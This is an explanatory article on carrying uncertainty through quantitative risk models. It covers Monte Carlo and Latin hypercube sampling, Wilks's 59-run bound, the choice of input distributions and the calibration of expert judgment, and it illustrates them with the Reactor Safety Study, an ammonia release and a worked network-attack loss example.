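# Propagating uncertainty through risk models: sampling, intervals, probability boxes and evidence theory

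## What does it mean to carry uncertainty through a risk model?

A risk model is a formula or network that computes harm, or the probability of harm, from a set of inputs. Engineers build risk models for reactors and chemical plants, insurers build them for floods, and researchers have recently begun to do so for advanced AI. Typical inputs are how often a pump fails, how likely a burglar is to get past a lock, or how much a day's outage costs. Analysts rarely know these numbers exactly. Uncertainty propagation means working out how uncertain the model's result is, given how uncertain its inputs are.

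A risk model can be written as Y = f(X1, ..., Xk), where the Xs are the inputs, f is the model and Y is the harm. Aven and Zio (2010) use this form to set out the problem in *Some considerations on the treatment of uncertainties in risk assessment*. They note that analysts usually treat uncertainty about f separately from uncertainty about the Xs, and that the methods for handling uncertainty about f are less settled.

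### What a best guess leaves out

The simplest way to run a risk model is to enter a best guess for each input and report the single result. A reader cannot tell from that result whether the true value might differ from it by ten per cent or by a factor of a hundred.

Running the model once with average inputs can also miss the average result. *Uncertainty in Quantitative Risk Analysis* (Abrahamsson, 2002) models a tank that loses 20 tonnes of ammonia in ten minutes. In one class of weather, the concentration 300 metres downwind was 19,990 milligrams per cubic metre in a wind of 1.5 metres per second, and 3,528 in a wind of 8.5. Concentration in this model is inversely proportional to wind speed. If the two winds are equally likely, the average wind speed is 5 metres per second, which gives a concentration of about 6,000. But the average of the two concentrations is about 11,760, nearly twice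 as much, because the lower wind raises the concentration by more than the higher wind reduces it.

The model's value at the average inputs equals the average result when f is a weighted sum or a product of inputs that vary independently. In other cases, there is no reason to expect the two to match. People's best guesses are also often the most likely value or the middle one, which may not be the average.

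A probability distribution describes how probability is spread over the values a quantity might take. For example, a forecaster might give a 30% chance of fewer than 10 break-in attempts next year, 50% for 10 to 50, and 20% for more than 50. The cumulative distribution function, or CDF, gives the probability that the quantity is no larger than a given value, so the forecaster's CDF at 50 attempts is 0.8. A quantile is the value at which the CDF reaches a given probability, so the forecaster's 80% quantile is 50 attempts.

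The median is the 50% quantile, the value that the quantity is equally likely to exceed or fall below. The mean is the average, with each value weighted by its probability. If the loss is $1 million in nine years out of ten and $91 million in the tenth, the median annual loss is $1 million and the mean is $10 million. Skewed results like this are common in risk models, so it matters a good deal whether a headline figure is the median or the mean. Even the mean is not enough for a risk-averse decision maker, who, as Paté-Cornell (2025) points out in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, puts extra weight on the extremes. A firm that a $50 million loss would bankrupt, for example, cares mostly about the tenth year.

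### Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty

Aleatory uncertainty is variation in the world itself, which would remain even if an analyst knew every parameter of the model. The word comes from the Latin *alea*, a die, as the National Research Council's *Risk Analysis and Uncertainty in Flood Damage Reduction Studies* (2000) explains. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge, which more evidence could reduce. In Paté-Cornell's example, uncertainty about the next throw of a die known to be fair is aleatory, while doubt about whether the die is fair is epistemic.

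The line between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty depends partly on the question. A lecture by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives the example of crack growth in a weld, which depends on the metal's copper content and the flaw's shape. For a weld picked at random, these properties have a statistical distribution, so the uncertainty about them counts as aleatory. For one particular weld, someone could in principle measure them, so the uncertainty counts as epistemic.

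The distinction matters because further study can reduce epistemic uncertainty, while planners need margins and spare capacity to handle aleatory uncertainty. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) judge that uncertainty about advanced AI is largely epistemic, because historical data is scarce and even developers cannot fully explain how their systems work. Kutej and Rass (2026), in *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, add a harder condition, ignorance, in which analysts cannot meaningfully give even a plausible range, let alone a distribution. Every propagation method needs at least a range as input, so the calculation cannot include this kind of ignorance.

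### A five-factor example

One small model will serve to compare the methods. Suppose criminals attack a company's network, and each attack has to get through three steps before it does damage: they must get in, reach the systems that matter, and disable them. The expected annual loss is

L = n × p1 × p2 × p3 × d

with these ranges for the five factors:

| Factor | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
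| n | attempts per year | 10 to 100 |
| p1 | probability that the first step succeeds | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| p2 | probability that the second step succeeds, given that the first did | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| p3 | probability that the third step succeeds, given that the first two did | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| d | damage per successful attack | $1 million to $10 million |

The words "given that" matter because the probability that two events both happen is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first, however closely the two are connected. So p1 × p2 × p3 is the correct probability that an attack gets all the way through. The formula does not determine whether p2 is likely to be high if p1 turns out to be high, as it would be if the attackers were more capable than anyone had supposed.

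L is an average over chance variation. Even if all five factors were known, one year might bring no successful attacks and the next year three, so the actual loss would scatter around L. The ranges in the table therefore express epistemic uncertainty, meaning that each factor has a true long-run value that nobody knows. The table doesn't show which values within a range are more likely. Some methods require the analyst to supply that information, while others work without it.

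### Honest and misleading ranges

An output range should be no narrower than the evidence warrants and should contain the true value at least as often as its stated probability. If an analyst publishes 90% ranges for a hundred quantities, at least ninety of them should contain the true value. Nobody can keep such a tally for a single rare catastrophe, so a critic has to ask which assumptions made the range as narrow as it is and what supports them.

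Abrahamsson describes a common way that analysts produce misleadingly narrow ranges. When they have no information about how the inputs depend on one another, they assume that the inputs are independent, which makes the output distribution narrower than the evidence justifies.

A range can also be too wide to use. Every probability lies between 0 and 1, so that range can't guide a decision. In the ammonia case, Abrahamsson first gave the inputs only as intervals. For the weather class above, the resulting concentration was between 1,878 and 45,273 milligrams per cubic metre. Across all weather classes, it was between 698 and 306,632, a factor of more than 400. Abrahamsson then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws random values for the inputs and runs the model on each draw. For the single weather class, the 95% quantile was 12,110, about a quarter of the interval's upper bound.

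The lower figure, 12,110, depends on assuming a bell curve for the wind speed, chosen distributions for the hole size and discharge rate, and independence among all of them. Preparing for 45,273 wastes money if those assumptions are sound, but if they are not, a planner has no good reason to be reassured by 12,110.

### The Reactor Safety Study

Much of the practice comes from nuclear engineering. Reactor designers used to pick a set of worst credible accidents and build the plant to withstand them. According to Aven and Zio, they believed that such a plant was also safe against every lesser accident. The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, took a different approach. Its director was Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In 1972 he proposed calculating the probabilities of innumerable chains of component failures and aggregating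 them, according to Wellock's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

Rasmussen's team had to estimate the risk of a meltdown because they could not measure it: commercial reactors of the relevant type had run for some 200 reactor-years without melting their fuel. The team did have failure data on pumps, pipes and valves, along with rates of operator and maintenance error, and they used two kinds of diagram to calculate the risk for the whole reactor from these data. An event tree starts from an initial failure, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether the system works or fails. A fault tree starts from the failure of one such system and traces it back, through "and" and "or" connections, to the component faults that could cause it. The fault trees supply the probabilities for the branches of the event tree, and the probability of a path is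 the product of the probabilities along it. The five-factor example is a single such path, with a frequency at the front and a cost at the end.

The team estimated the probability of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. For a hundred reactors, they estimated the chance of an accident that soon kills 1,000 or more people at one in a million per year. The executive summary gave the uncertainty on such probabilities as a factor of five either way, which gives a range for this accident of one in five million to one in 200,000 per year.

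Critics attacked the calculations, and the NRC appointed an outside panel under the physicist Harold Lewis. The panel's *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) called the fault-tree and event-tree method sound and recommended wider use of it. The panel could not tell whether the core melt probability was too high or too low, but it was certain that the error bands were too narrow. It blamed thin data, poor statistics and inconsistent propagation of uncertainties through the calculation. It also faulted the treatment of common cause failures, in which one event, such as a fire, disables several safety systems at once.

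The industry side disputed part of this. An article named after the study, *WASH-1400* (1981), cites a report from the Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research body, which held that the bounds were perhaps too narrow but not necessarily by much. Another defence, Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, concluded that the study's mean was most likely too high by a factor of 12 and its error bars too small by a factor of 13. Even this defence found the range too narrow, so a cautious central estimate does not ensure that the range around it is wide enough.

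The NRC disavowed the executive summary, and the method fell out of favour. It regained favour after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which involved a small loss of coolant and operator error. *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history by the NRC's historian Thomas Wellock, notes that Rasmussen's team had identified both as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown.

### Six levels of treatment

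Risk analyses differ widely in how much they tell a reader about uncertainty. Paté-Cornell (1996), in *Uncertainties in risk analysis*, sorted them into six levels, and Abrahamsson gives a fuller account of each. Applied to the network attack, they look like this:

| Level | What the analyst produces | For the network attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | a hazard, without numbers | criminals could disable critical systems |
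| 1 | the worst case | the largest loss anyone can construct |
| 2 | a plausible upper bound | L with every factor at the top of its range |
| 3 | a central value | L from one best guess per factor |
| 4 | one distribution | a single curve for the year's loss |
| 5 | a family of distributions | one curve for the year's loss for each plausible set of factors |

Level 0 is enough when the remedy is cheap and the decision obvious. At level 1, someone can always imagine a worse case, so engineers often use level 2 instead. Its upper bounds, though, are a poor basis for choosing between risks. Ranked by plausible maximum, a hazard with a maximum of $100 million and a mean of $1 million comes above one with a maximum of $50 million and a mean of $10 million, although the second costs ten times as much on average. The central values used at level 3 avoid that distortion but don't show the spread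 of possible losses.

Level 4 again gives a spread of results, with aleatory and epistemic uncertainty merged into one curve. Abrahamsson warns that risk analysis in its simplest form produces a distribution from best estimates of the parameters, so the curve shows only random variation and leaves out uncertainty about the parameters themselves. Such a curve is too narrow, even though it looks like a full account of the uncertainty.

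Level 5 separates chance variation from lack of knowledge. Each curve shows how the loss would vary by chance if one set of factors were true, and the distance between the curves shows how much the analyst does not know. Abrahamsson did this for the ammonia tank by running 40 simulations of 10,000 draws each. In every simulation, two multipliers between 0.5 and 1.5 represented possible error in the physical models. But Abrahamsson also cites evaluations in which models of hazardous gases missed the observed concentrations by up to a factor of ten, so the true error could be far larger than those multipliers allow. Even an analysis at this top level can give too narrow a range if its input ranges are too narrow.

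## How do Monte Carlo and Latin hypercube sampling work?

Kutej and Rass found in a literature review that probabilistic methods, such as the Monte Carlo simulations Abrahamsson ran for the ammonia tank, are still the most common in risk management. These methods require a probability distribution for every input and an assumption about how the inputs depend on one another.

For the network attack, suppose the five factors are independent and each has a log-uniform distribution, one of several its range would allow. The logarithm of each factor is then equally likely to fall anywhere in its range, so the number of attempts, n, is as likely to lie between 10 and 20 as between 50 and 100.

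### From random numbers to a distribution of losses

A computer's random number generator supplies numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. To turn one of these numbers, u, into a value of an input, the program finds the value at which the input's CDF equals u. The CDF climbs most steeply where values are most likely, so most of the random numbers lead to values there. For a log-uniform input between a and b, the result is x = a × (b/a)^u. One draw for the network attack might look like this:

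| Factor | Random number u | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | 0.62 | 10 × 10^u | 41.7 |
| p1 | 0.15 | 0.1 × 5^u | 0.127 |
| p2 | 0.88 | 0.1 × 5^u | 0.412 |
| p3 | 0.47 | 0.1 × 5^u | 0.213 |
| d | 0.33 | $1 million × 10^u | $2.14 million |

Multiplying the five values gives an expected annual loss L of about $1 million. The program repeats this, say, 10,000 times with new random numbers and sorts the 10,000 losses from lowest to highest. The 5,000th loss estimates the median, and the 500th and 9,500th estimate the ends of the 90% range. The method also works when the model is a program with thousands of lines of code, because the analyst only has to run it. Helton and Davis (2002), in *Latin Hypercube Sampling and the Propagation of Uncertainty*, count this among the method's main advantages.

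This example can be checked by hand because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. With damage in millions of dollars, log10 n is uniform between 1 and 2, the logarithm of each probability between −1 and −0.301, and log10 d between 0 and 1. The midpoints are 1.5, −0.6505 (three times) and 0.5, which sum to 0.0485. The sum has a symmetric distribution, so its midpoint is also its median, and the median loss is 10^0.0485, or $1.12 million.

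Variance measures spread as the average squared distance from the mean, and the standard deviation is its square root. A uniform distribution of width w has a variance of w²/12, so n and d contribute 0.0833 each and the three probabilities 0.0407 each. The total is 0.289, which gives a standard deviation of 0.537. A sum of five such terms roughly follows a bell curve, in which 90% of values lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the mean. About 90% of values of log10 L therefore lie between −0.84 and 0.93, which puts L between about $0.15 million and $8.6 million. The exact distribution gives $0.145 million and $8.62 million.

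The mean of a log-uniform input is (b − a)/ln(b/a), which gives means of 39.1 attempts, 0.2485 for each probability and $3.91 million of damage. The factors are independent, so the mean loss is the product of these means, about $2.35 million. That is more than twice the median, and L has only a 28% chance of exceeding the mean.

### How many runs are enough?

A second simulation with different random numbers would give slightly different answers. The typical error in an estimated mean is the output's standard deviation divided by √N, where N is the number of runs, so each extra digit of accuracy requires a hundred times as many runs. L has a standard deviation of $3.70 million, so the typical error is $370,000 with 100 runs, $37,000 with 10,000 and $3,700 with a million.

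The number of inputs doesn't appear in this formula. Kreinovich, Beck and colleagues point out in *Monte-Carlo-Type Techniques for Processing Interval Uncertainty, and Their Engineering Applications* that the number of runs needed depends only on the accuracy wanted. By contrast, trying every combination of ten values per input would take 100,000 runs for five inputs and 10^20 for twenty.

Quantile estimates also have sampling errors, which an analyst can bound by counting outputs. In 1,000 runs, about 950 outputs should fall below the true 95% quantile, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.95 × 0.05), or 6.9. Roughly the 936th and 964th sorted outputs are therefore the limits of a 95% confidence interval, which would contain the true quantile in about 95% of repeated simulations. For the network attack, the limits would typically be near $7.5 million and $10.3 million. With 100,000 runs,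 they would be within about 2% of the true $8.6 million.

Rare events are much harder to estimate. If an accident has a one-in-10,000 chance of occurring in any run, a simulation of 10,000 runs has a 37% chance of containing no accidents. The relative error of the estimated probability is about 1/√(pN), where p is the true probability and N is the number of runs. An error of 10% therefore requires about a hundred accidents, which takes about a million runs.

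Stratified sampling can reduce that number. The analyst divides the possible inputs into regions and samples each one separately, so that even a rare but disastrous region is sampled, then weights the results by the regions' probabilities. Helton and Davis observe that the event trees and fault trees behind many large studies amount to procedures for finding such regions and their probabilities. However, the analyst has to know in advance which inputs lead to disaster, and regions that suit one output may not suit another.

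### Wilks's 59 runs

Some reactor simulations are too slow to run thousands of times, and safety regulators often need only an upper bound. The statistician Samuel Wilks found a way to calculate one from very few runs. Each independent run has a 95% chance of falling below the output's true 95% quantile, so all N runs fall below it with probability 0.95^N. The highest output is therefore at or above the true quantile with probability 1 − 0.95^N, which first exceeds 95% at N = 59. An analyst can run the model 59 times and have 95% confidence that the highest output is at or above the 95% quantile. Engineers call this output a 95/95 bound. The formula does not depend on the shape of the output distribution or the number of inputs.

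Mui and Kozlowski (2017), in *Confirmation of Wilks' Method with TRACE Modeling of BWR Spray Cooling*, tested the formula on a simulation of emergency cooling in a reactor. They ran the simulation 1,000 times while varying 31 inputs, then drew 1,000 random sets of 59 from those runs. The highest fuel temperature exceeded the 95% quantile in 949 of the sets when the inputs had uniform distributions and in 948 when they had bell-shaped ones. Chance easily explains why both results fall just short of 950.

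The bound is often far too high. For a bell curve, the true 95% quantile is 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, but Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, got a bound of 2.313 with 59 runs. For the network attack, the highest of 59 losses would typically be about $17 million, twice the true quantile. With 93 runs, an analyst may use the second-highest output, and with 124 the third-highest, which usually gives a closer bound. A regulator may not mind the excess. Mendizábal Sanz (2024), in *Basis of Best-Estimate Plus Uncertainties (BEPU) Methodologies in Deterministic Safety Analysis*, a book from Spain's nuclear regulator, notes that less efficient methods can be attractive because they add a safety margin.

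Pal and Makai (2004), in *Statistical considerations on safety analysis*, object that repeating the procedure may well give a higher limit. A second set of 59 runs has an even chance of containing a higher maximum than the first. The 95% guarantee still holds for a single attempt, but this variation gives an applicant a reason to try again and report the lower result. With two attempts, the confidence in the lower maximum falls to about 90%.

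### Latin hypercube sampling

Latin hypercube sampling spreads a small number of runs more evenly than Monte Carlo sampling does. Helton and Davis trace it to criticism of the *Reactor Safety Study*, which led the NRC and its contractors to look for better ways to carry uncertainty through complex models. The statistician W. J. Conover devised the method, and McKay, Beckman and Conover published it in *A Comparison of Three Methods for Selecting Values of Input Variables* (1979, reprinted 2000).

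For N runs, the program divides each input's range into N slices of equal probability and draws one value at random from each slice. It then matches the values of the different inputs at random, using each value once. Here is a sample of five runs for two of the inputs in the network attack:

| Run | Slice of n | Value of n | Slice of p1 | Value of p1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 to 15.8 | 12 | 0.263 to 0.362 | 0.31 |
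| 2 | 15.8 to 25.1 | 21 | 0.100 to 0.138 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 25.1 to 39.8 | 33 | 0.362 to 0.500 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 39.8 to 63.1 | 48 | 0.138 to 0.190 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 63.1 to 100 | 89 | 0.190 to 0.263 | 0.22 |

Every slice of n and every slice of p1 appears exactly once in the five Latin hypercube runs. Five ordinary random draws would cover all five slices of n less than 4% of the time. The Latin hypercube runs still cover only five of the 25 combinations of slices, so the sample is spread evenly over each input but not over their combinations.

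McKay and colleagues tested the method on a program that simulated pressure loss in a ruptured water pipe, with four uncertain inputs. They took 50 samples of 16 runs each. The estimated mean pressure varied about a quarter as much from sample to sample as it did with random sampling. By the √N rule, random sampling would have needed about 256 runs to do as well. They also proved that Latin hypercube sampling is never worse than random sampling for estimating a mean or a CDF if the output moves in only one direction as each input rises. The network attack meets this condition, since raising any factor raises the loss.

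Helton and Davis compared the methods on two simple functions, one of which rose and fell sharply as an input increased. They drew ten samples at each of three sizes (25, 50 and 100 runs). The estimated CDFs varied less with Latin hypercube sampling for both functions, so it can have an advantage even where the theorem doesn't apply.

### Where Latin hypercube sampling helps little

Stein (1987), in *Large Sample Properties of Simulations Using Latin Hypercube Sampling*, explained how much the method gains. Any output can be split into a constant, a separate contribution from each input alone, and a remainder:

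Y = μ + g1(X1) + ... + gk(Xk) + r(X1, ..., Xk)

The remainder, r, contains the interactions, in which the effect of one input depends on the values of others. With random sampling, the variance of the estimated mean is the variance of all these parts divided by N. With Latin hypercube sampling, it is approximately the variance of r alone divided by N when N is large. Each input covers its whole range evenly in every sample, so its separate contribution averages out to nearly the same value each time, but the inputs' values are matched at random, which does not even out the interactions.

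In the network attack, the loss L is a product of independent factors. Let c be each factor's variance divided by the square of its mean. In units of the squared mean loss, the separate contributions add up to the sum of the c's, and the total variance is the product of the (1 + c)'s minus 1. Here c is 0.407 for n and d and 0.207 for each probability, so the separate contributions come to 1.44 out of a total of 2.48, or 58%. By removing them, Latin hypercube sampling cuts the typical error in the mean by 35%, a useful gain but much smaller than McKay and colleagues achieved. For the logarithm of L, which is a pure sum, it removes almost all the error.

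The gain is smaller still in the tail. To estimate the chance that L exceeds $8.6 million, the program scores each run as 1 or 0, and a score of 1 usually takes several high factors at once. The factors' separate contributions make up only about 25% of the variance of that score, so the typical error falls by about 13%. At worst, the method gains nothing in large samples, as with the product of two inputs that each range evenly from −1 to 1, where neither input has any average effect by itself. Helton and Davis add that the advantage disappears when the output fluctuates on a scale much finer than the slices, and that it hardly matters when the model runs quickly, because the analyst can take a larger sample.

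Latin hypercube draws are also not independent, so the usual error formula and Wilks's argument don't strictly apply. Analysts can instead draw several Latin hypercube samples with different random numbers and see how much the answers differ.

Quasi-Monte Carlo methods are also designed to cover combinations of inputs evenly. They replace the random numbers with a fixed sequence, such as the one devised by the mathematician Ilya Sobol', in which each new point falls in a gap left by earlier ones. For sufficiently smooth models with k inputs, the error is at most a multiple of (log N)^k/N, which eventually shrinks much faster than 1/√N. But with five inputs, and ignoring constants, this bound falls below 1/√N only after about 10^15 runs. In practice, the methods often do well with far fewer runs, especially when most of the variation in the output comes from single inputs and pairs of inputs.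 They do less well when the output jumps suddenly, as a 0-or-1 score does. A fixed sequence gives no direct measure of its own error, so analysts often shift or scramble it at random several times and compare the results.

### Two loops

So far, each run has produced L, which averages out the chance variation between years. To separate that variation from uncertainty about the factors, an analyst can use two loops. The outer loop represents epistemic uncertainty by drawing a set of factors. The inner loop holds those factors fixed and simulates many years to represent aleatory uncertainty. Each pass through the outer loop produces one curve for the year's loss, and together the curves form the family that Paté-Cornell places at level 5.

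The US Department of Energy used this method for the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an underground store for radioactive waste in New Mexico. The rules required releases over 10,000 years to have less than a one in 10 chance of exceeding a set limit, and less than a one in 1,000 chance of exceeding ten times that limit. In the 1996 assessment, which Helton and Davis describe, the outer loop used three Latin hypercube samples of 100 draws each, covering 57 uncertain quantities such as the permeability of the rock and the corrosion rate of steel. For each draw, the inner loop generated 10,000 random futures, which differed in when and where people drilled into the site.

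That makes three million futures, far too many to run through the full models, so the analysts ran a smaller number and constructed the rest from those results. The calculation produced 300 curves, all well within the limits. The average and percentile curves from the three samples were nearly identical, which suggests that 100 draws per sample were enough.

An analyst who merges the loops draws new factors for every simulated year and gets one curve, the average of the family. In the network attack example, if successful attacks arrive independently at a rate of λ = n × p1 × p2 × p3 per year, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − e^−λ. The outer loop gives a 90% range of 6% to 86% for this chance, while the merged calculation gives a single figure of 36%.

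For one company in one year, 36% is the right probability to use, given the assumed distributions. An insurer covering 100 companies that all face the same unknown factors would expect about 27 to 45 of them to suffer a successful attack if it treated 36% as a known rate. But if the true chance is 6%, the number will be around 6, and if it is 86%, around 86. Chance variation averages out over many companies, whereas an error in the shared factors affects them all. Merging the loops hides this shared risk and how much the insurer could learn from better data.

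Helton and Davis disagree with people who dislike Monte Carlo on principle. They argue that doubts about a model or its input distributions are no reason to doubt the sampling, which is only a way of doing the calculation. By the same reasoning, better sampling cannot make up for doubtful inputs. With a million runs, the typical sampling error in the network attack's mean loss is $3,700. If the maximum damage per attack were $20 million instead of $10 million, the mean loss would rise from $2.35 million to $3.8 million, a change about 400 times as large as that error.

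## Which distribution should stand for a number nobody has measured?

The mean loss of $2.35 million for the network attack depends on the choice of log-uniform distributions as well as on the ranges. Suppose the analyst keeps the ranges but makes every factor uniform, so that each value within its range is as likely as any other. Each mean is then the midpoint of its range, which is 55 for attempts, 0.3 for each probability and $5.5 million for damage. Multiplying these gives a mean loss of about $8.2 million. No factor's mean rises by more than 41%, but together the five increases multiply the mean loss by 3.5. The chance of a loss above $8.6 million rises from 5% to nearly a third.

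### The usual candidates

Suppose an expert says that there will be between 10 and 100 attempts a year and that 30 is the best guess. Common distributions give quite different results from these numbers:

| Family | Numbers used | Mean n | Chance that n exceeds 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 10 and 100 as limits | 55 | 33% |
| Log-uniform | 10 and 100 as limits | 39.1 | 15% |
| Triangular | 10 and 100 as limits, 30 as most likely | 46.7 | 14% |
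| PERT | 10 and 100 as limits, 30 as most likely | 38.3 | 4% |
| Lognormal | 10 and 100 as 5% and 95% quantiles | 40.4 | 13% |

The uniform and log-uniform distributions don't use the best guess, and both assign zero probability to values outside the limits. If the expert meant 10 and 100 as the 5% and 95% quantiles, the uniform distribution should run from 5 to 105.

The density of a triangular distribution rises in a straight line from the lower limit a to the most likely value m, then falls in a straight line to the upper limit b. Its mean is (a + m + b)/3, so an upper limit that the expert has barely thought about affects the mean as much as the best guess does. The PERT distribution, named after a 1950s project-planning method, replaces the triangle with a smooth curve whose mean is (a + 4m + b)/6. The weight of 4 is a convention. Using it assumes that the best guess deserves a good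 deal of trust, and makes high values much rarer than they are under the triangle.

PERT is a stretched version of the beta distribution, which covers the values from 0 to 1 and therefore suits probabilities. The beta distribution's density is proportional to p^(α−1) × (1−p)^(β−1), and its mean is α/(α + β). If an analyst starts from a uniform distribution and sees s successes in N trials, the result is a beta distribution with α = s + 1 and β = N − s + 1. Without trials, a program can search for the α and β that reproduce an expert's quantiles. For quantiles of 0.1 and 0.5, α is about 3.5 and β is about 9. This distribution is as narrow as one based on ten or eleven real trials, which is a strong claim about a step nobody has tried. Published models of AI-enabled cyberattacks use both beta and PERT fits, and the fitting can distort what the experts said.

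A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm follows a bell curve, as the product of many independent factors roughly does. To fit a lognormal to the 5% and 95% quantiles, the analyst sets the median to the square root of their product. The standard deviation of the natural logarithm, σ, is ln(95% quantile / 5% quantile) / 3.29, and the mean is the median times e^(σ²/2). A lognormal has no upper limit, so one used for a probability can produce values above 1. If its 5% and 95% quantiles are 0.1 and 0.5, this happens about once in 900 draws. A lognormal also has only two parameters, so it generally cannot match three quantiles. In this case the fitted median of 31.6 is close enough to the expert's best guess of 30, but if the two were far apart, the analyst would need a more flexible family.

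### Equal ignorance about what?

The usual argument for a uniform distribution is the principle of indifference: someone with no reason to favour one possibility over another should give them equal probabilities. This works for a die, which has six faces however one describes it, but a continuous quantity has no such fixed list of possibilities.

Ten to 100 attempts a year means an average gap of 3.65 to 36.5 days between attempts. An analyst who knows nothing about the number of attempts also knows nothing about the gap, but the two cannot both have uniform distributions. The table shows the results of spreading probability evenly over different ways of expressing the same quantity.

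| Spread evenly over | Median n | Mean n | Mean loss if applied to all five factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| the factor, x | 55 | 55 | $8.2 million |
| its logarithm, log x | 31.6 | 39.1 | $2.35 million |
| its reciprocal, 1/x | 18.2 | 25.6 | $0.53 million |

The mean loss varies by a factor of 15, and all three rows start from the same ranges and the same professed ignorance.

The log-uniform distribution is a reasonable default for a positive quantity whose order of magnitude is unknown, because changing the units makes no difference and, if n is log-uniform, so is 1/n. It works less well for probabilities, because the result depends on whether it is applied to the chance of success or the chance of failure. If the chance of success is log-uniform between 0.1 and 0.5, its mean is 0.25, but if the chance of failure is log-uniform over the equivalent range, 0.5 to 0.9, the mean chance of success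 is 0.32.

The uniform distribution is still a common default. *LLM-Prior* (2025), which proposes a way to get distributions from language models, tells a model that nothing is known about a probability and describes the uniform distribution the model returns as the correct choice. That choice is standard, but someone who thinks in odds would have chosen a different distribution.

### Maximum entropy

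In 1957 the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed a more general rule, which is to choose the distribution with the highest entropy among those that agree with what is known. Entropy, −Σ p ln p, measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. If we know only that a die's long-run average is 4.5 instead of the usual 3.5, the rule gives probabilities that rise from about 5% for a one to 35% for a six.

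Defenders of the maximum entropy distribution argue that any other distribution would include information the analyst doesn't have. A counting argument also supports it. If you deal out a huge number of tiny units of probability at random among the six faces of a die and throw away every result that doesn't average 4.5, nearly all the remaining results are close to the maximum entropy distribution.

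For continuous quantities, the maximum-entropy rule gives a uniform distribution if only the limits are known, an exponential one if the quantity is positive and only its mean is known, and a normal one if the mean and variance are known. But the entropy of a continuous distribution changes when the analyst re-expresses the quantity. Maximising it over n makes n uniform, while maximising it over log n makes n log-uniform, so the result still depends on the analyst's choice of scale, which is the problem the rule was supposed to solve. Jaynes's repair was to measure entropy relative to a background distribution that represents complete ignorance, but the analyst then has to choose that distribution.

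This matters less when the expert has given more than the limits. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, describe a fit of this kind to an expert's 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. With a uniform background, the probability is spread evenly between neighbouring quantiles, and the range extends a little beyond the outer ones. For quantiles of 10, 30 and 100 attempts, this gives a mean of about 44, while a log-uniform background gives about 40. The two differ by 8%, compared with 41% when the analyst had only the limits, so asking the expert for a median removes most of the disagreement about the middle of the distribution.

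### The top five per cent

An expert's 5% and 95% quantiles don't determine the tail of the distribution. Suppose an expert puts these quantiles at $1 million and $10 million for damage per attack. A lognormal distribution fitted to them has a mean of $4.0 million and a 99% quantile of $16 million. If we keep this distribution up to $10 million but replace the top 5% with a Pareto tail, in which the chance of exceeding x is proportional to 1/x^1.1, the result still matches both of the expert's quantiles. However, the mean rises to $8.8 million and the 99% quantile to $43 million. With an exponent of 1 or less, the mean would be infinite.

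Three quantiles from an expert cannot distinguish these two distributions. A limit on the possible damage helps more. If the company cannot lose more than $100 million in one attack, the mean with the Pareto tail drops to $4.9 million. Asking for the most that the company, the insurer or the population at risk could lose is therefore often more useful than asking for a better median.

### How often experts' intervals contain the truth

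All of this assumes that the expert's numbers are sound. An analyst can check them by asking experts about quantities whose true values the analyst knows or will soon learn, and counting how often the experts' intervals contain the truth. Nane and Cooke use 49 studies in which 526 experts made 6,761 such forecasts in their own fields. The true values fell far too often at the extremes of the experts' distributions. In one of the studies, on ice sheets, 20 experts each answered 16 questions, and their 90% intervals contained the truth in at most 60% of the 320 cases.

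The experts also made similar errors. In the ice sheet study, differences between questions accounted for 55% of the variance in where the truth fell within the experts' distributions, and differences between experts accounted for less than 2%. Nearly everyone guessed too low on two of the questions, so a larger panel would not have helped much with those.

How experts are asked makes some difference to their overconfidence. Interviewers usually fix the confidence level and ask for an interval to match. Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, tried a four-step question. Experts give a realistic lower limit, a realistic upper limit and a best guess, then say how confident they are that the interval contains the truth. The analyst can rescale the answers to a common level. In three studies with 79 epidemiologists, ecologists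 and other specialists, intervals at the 80% level contained the truth 68% of the time. The experts were still overconfident, though less so than in earlier research. The advantage over the three-step version, which fixes the confidence level, was uncertain, with a confidence interval from almost nothing to a large effect.

### Cooke's performance weights

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. Each expert gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for about ten "seed" questions from the field whose answers the analyst knows. The quantiles create four bands, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. The analyst calculates 2N Σ s ln(s/p), where N is the number of questions, s is the actual share in each band and p is the expected share. The expert's accuracy score is the approximate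 probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

The score falls steeply as an expert misses more questions. With ten questions, an expert who misses four, two on each side, with the rest split evenly around the median, scores 0.10. One who misses six in the same balanced way scores 0.002. An expert's weight is this score multiplied by a measure of how narrow the distributions are, and experts below a cut-off get no weight. The accuracy score varies so much more than the narrowness measure that narrow intervals rarely make up for poor calibration. *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) reports that only 26% of 530 experts scored above 0.05.

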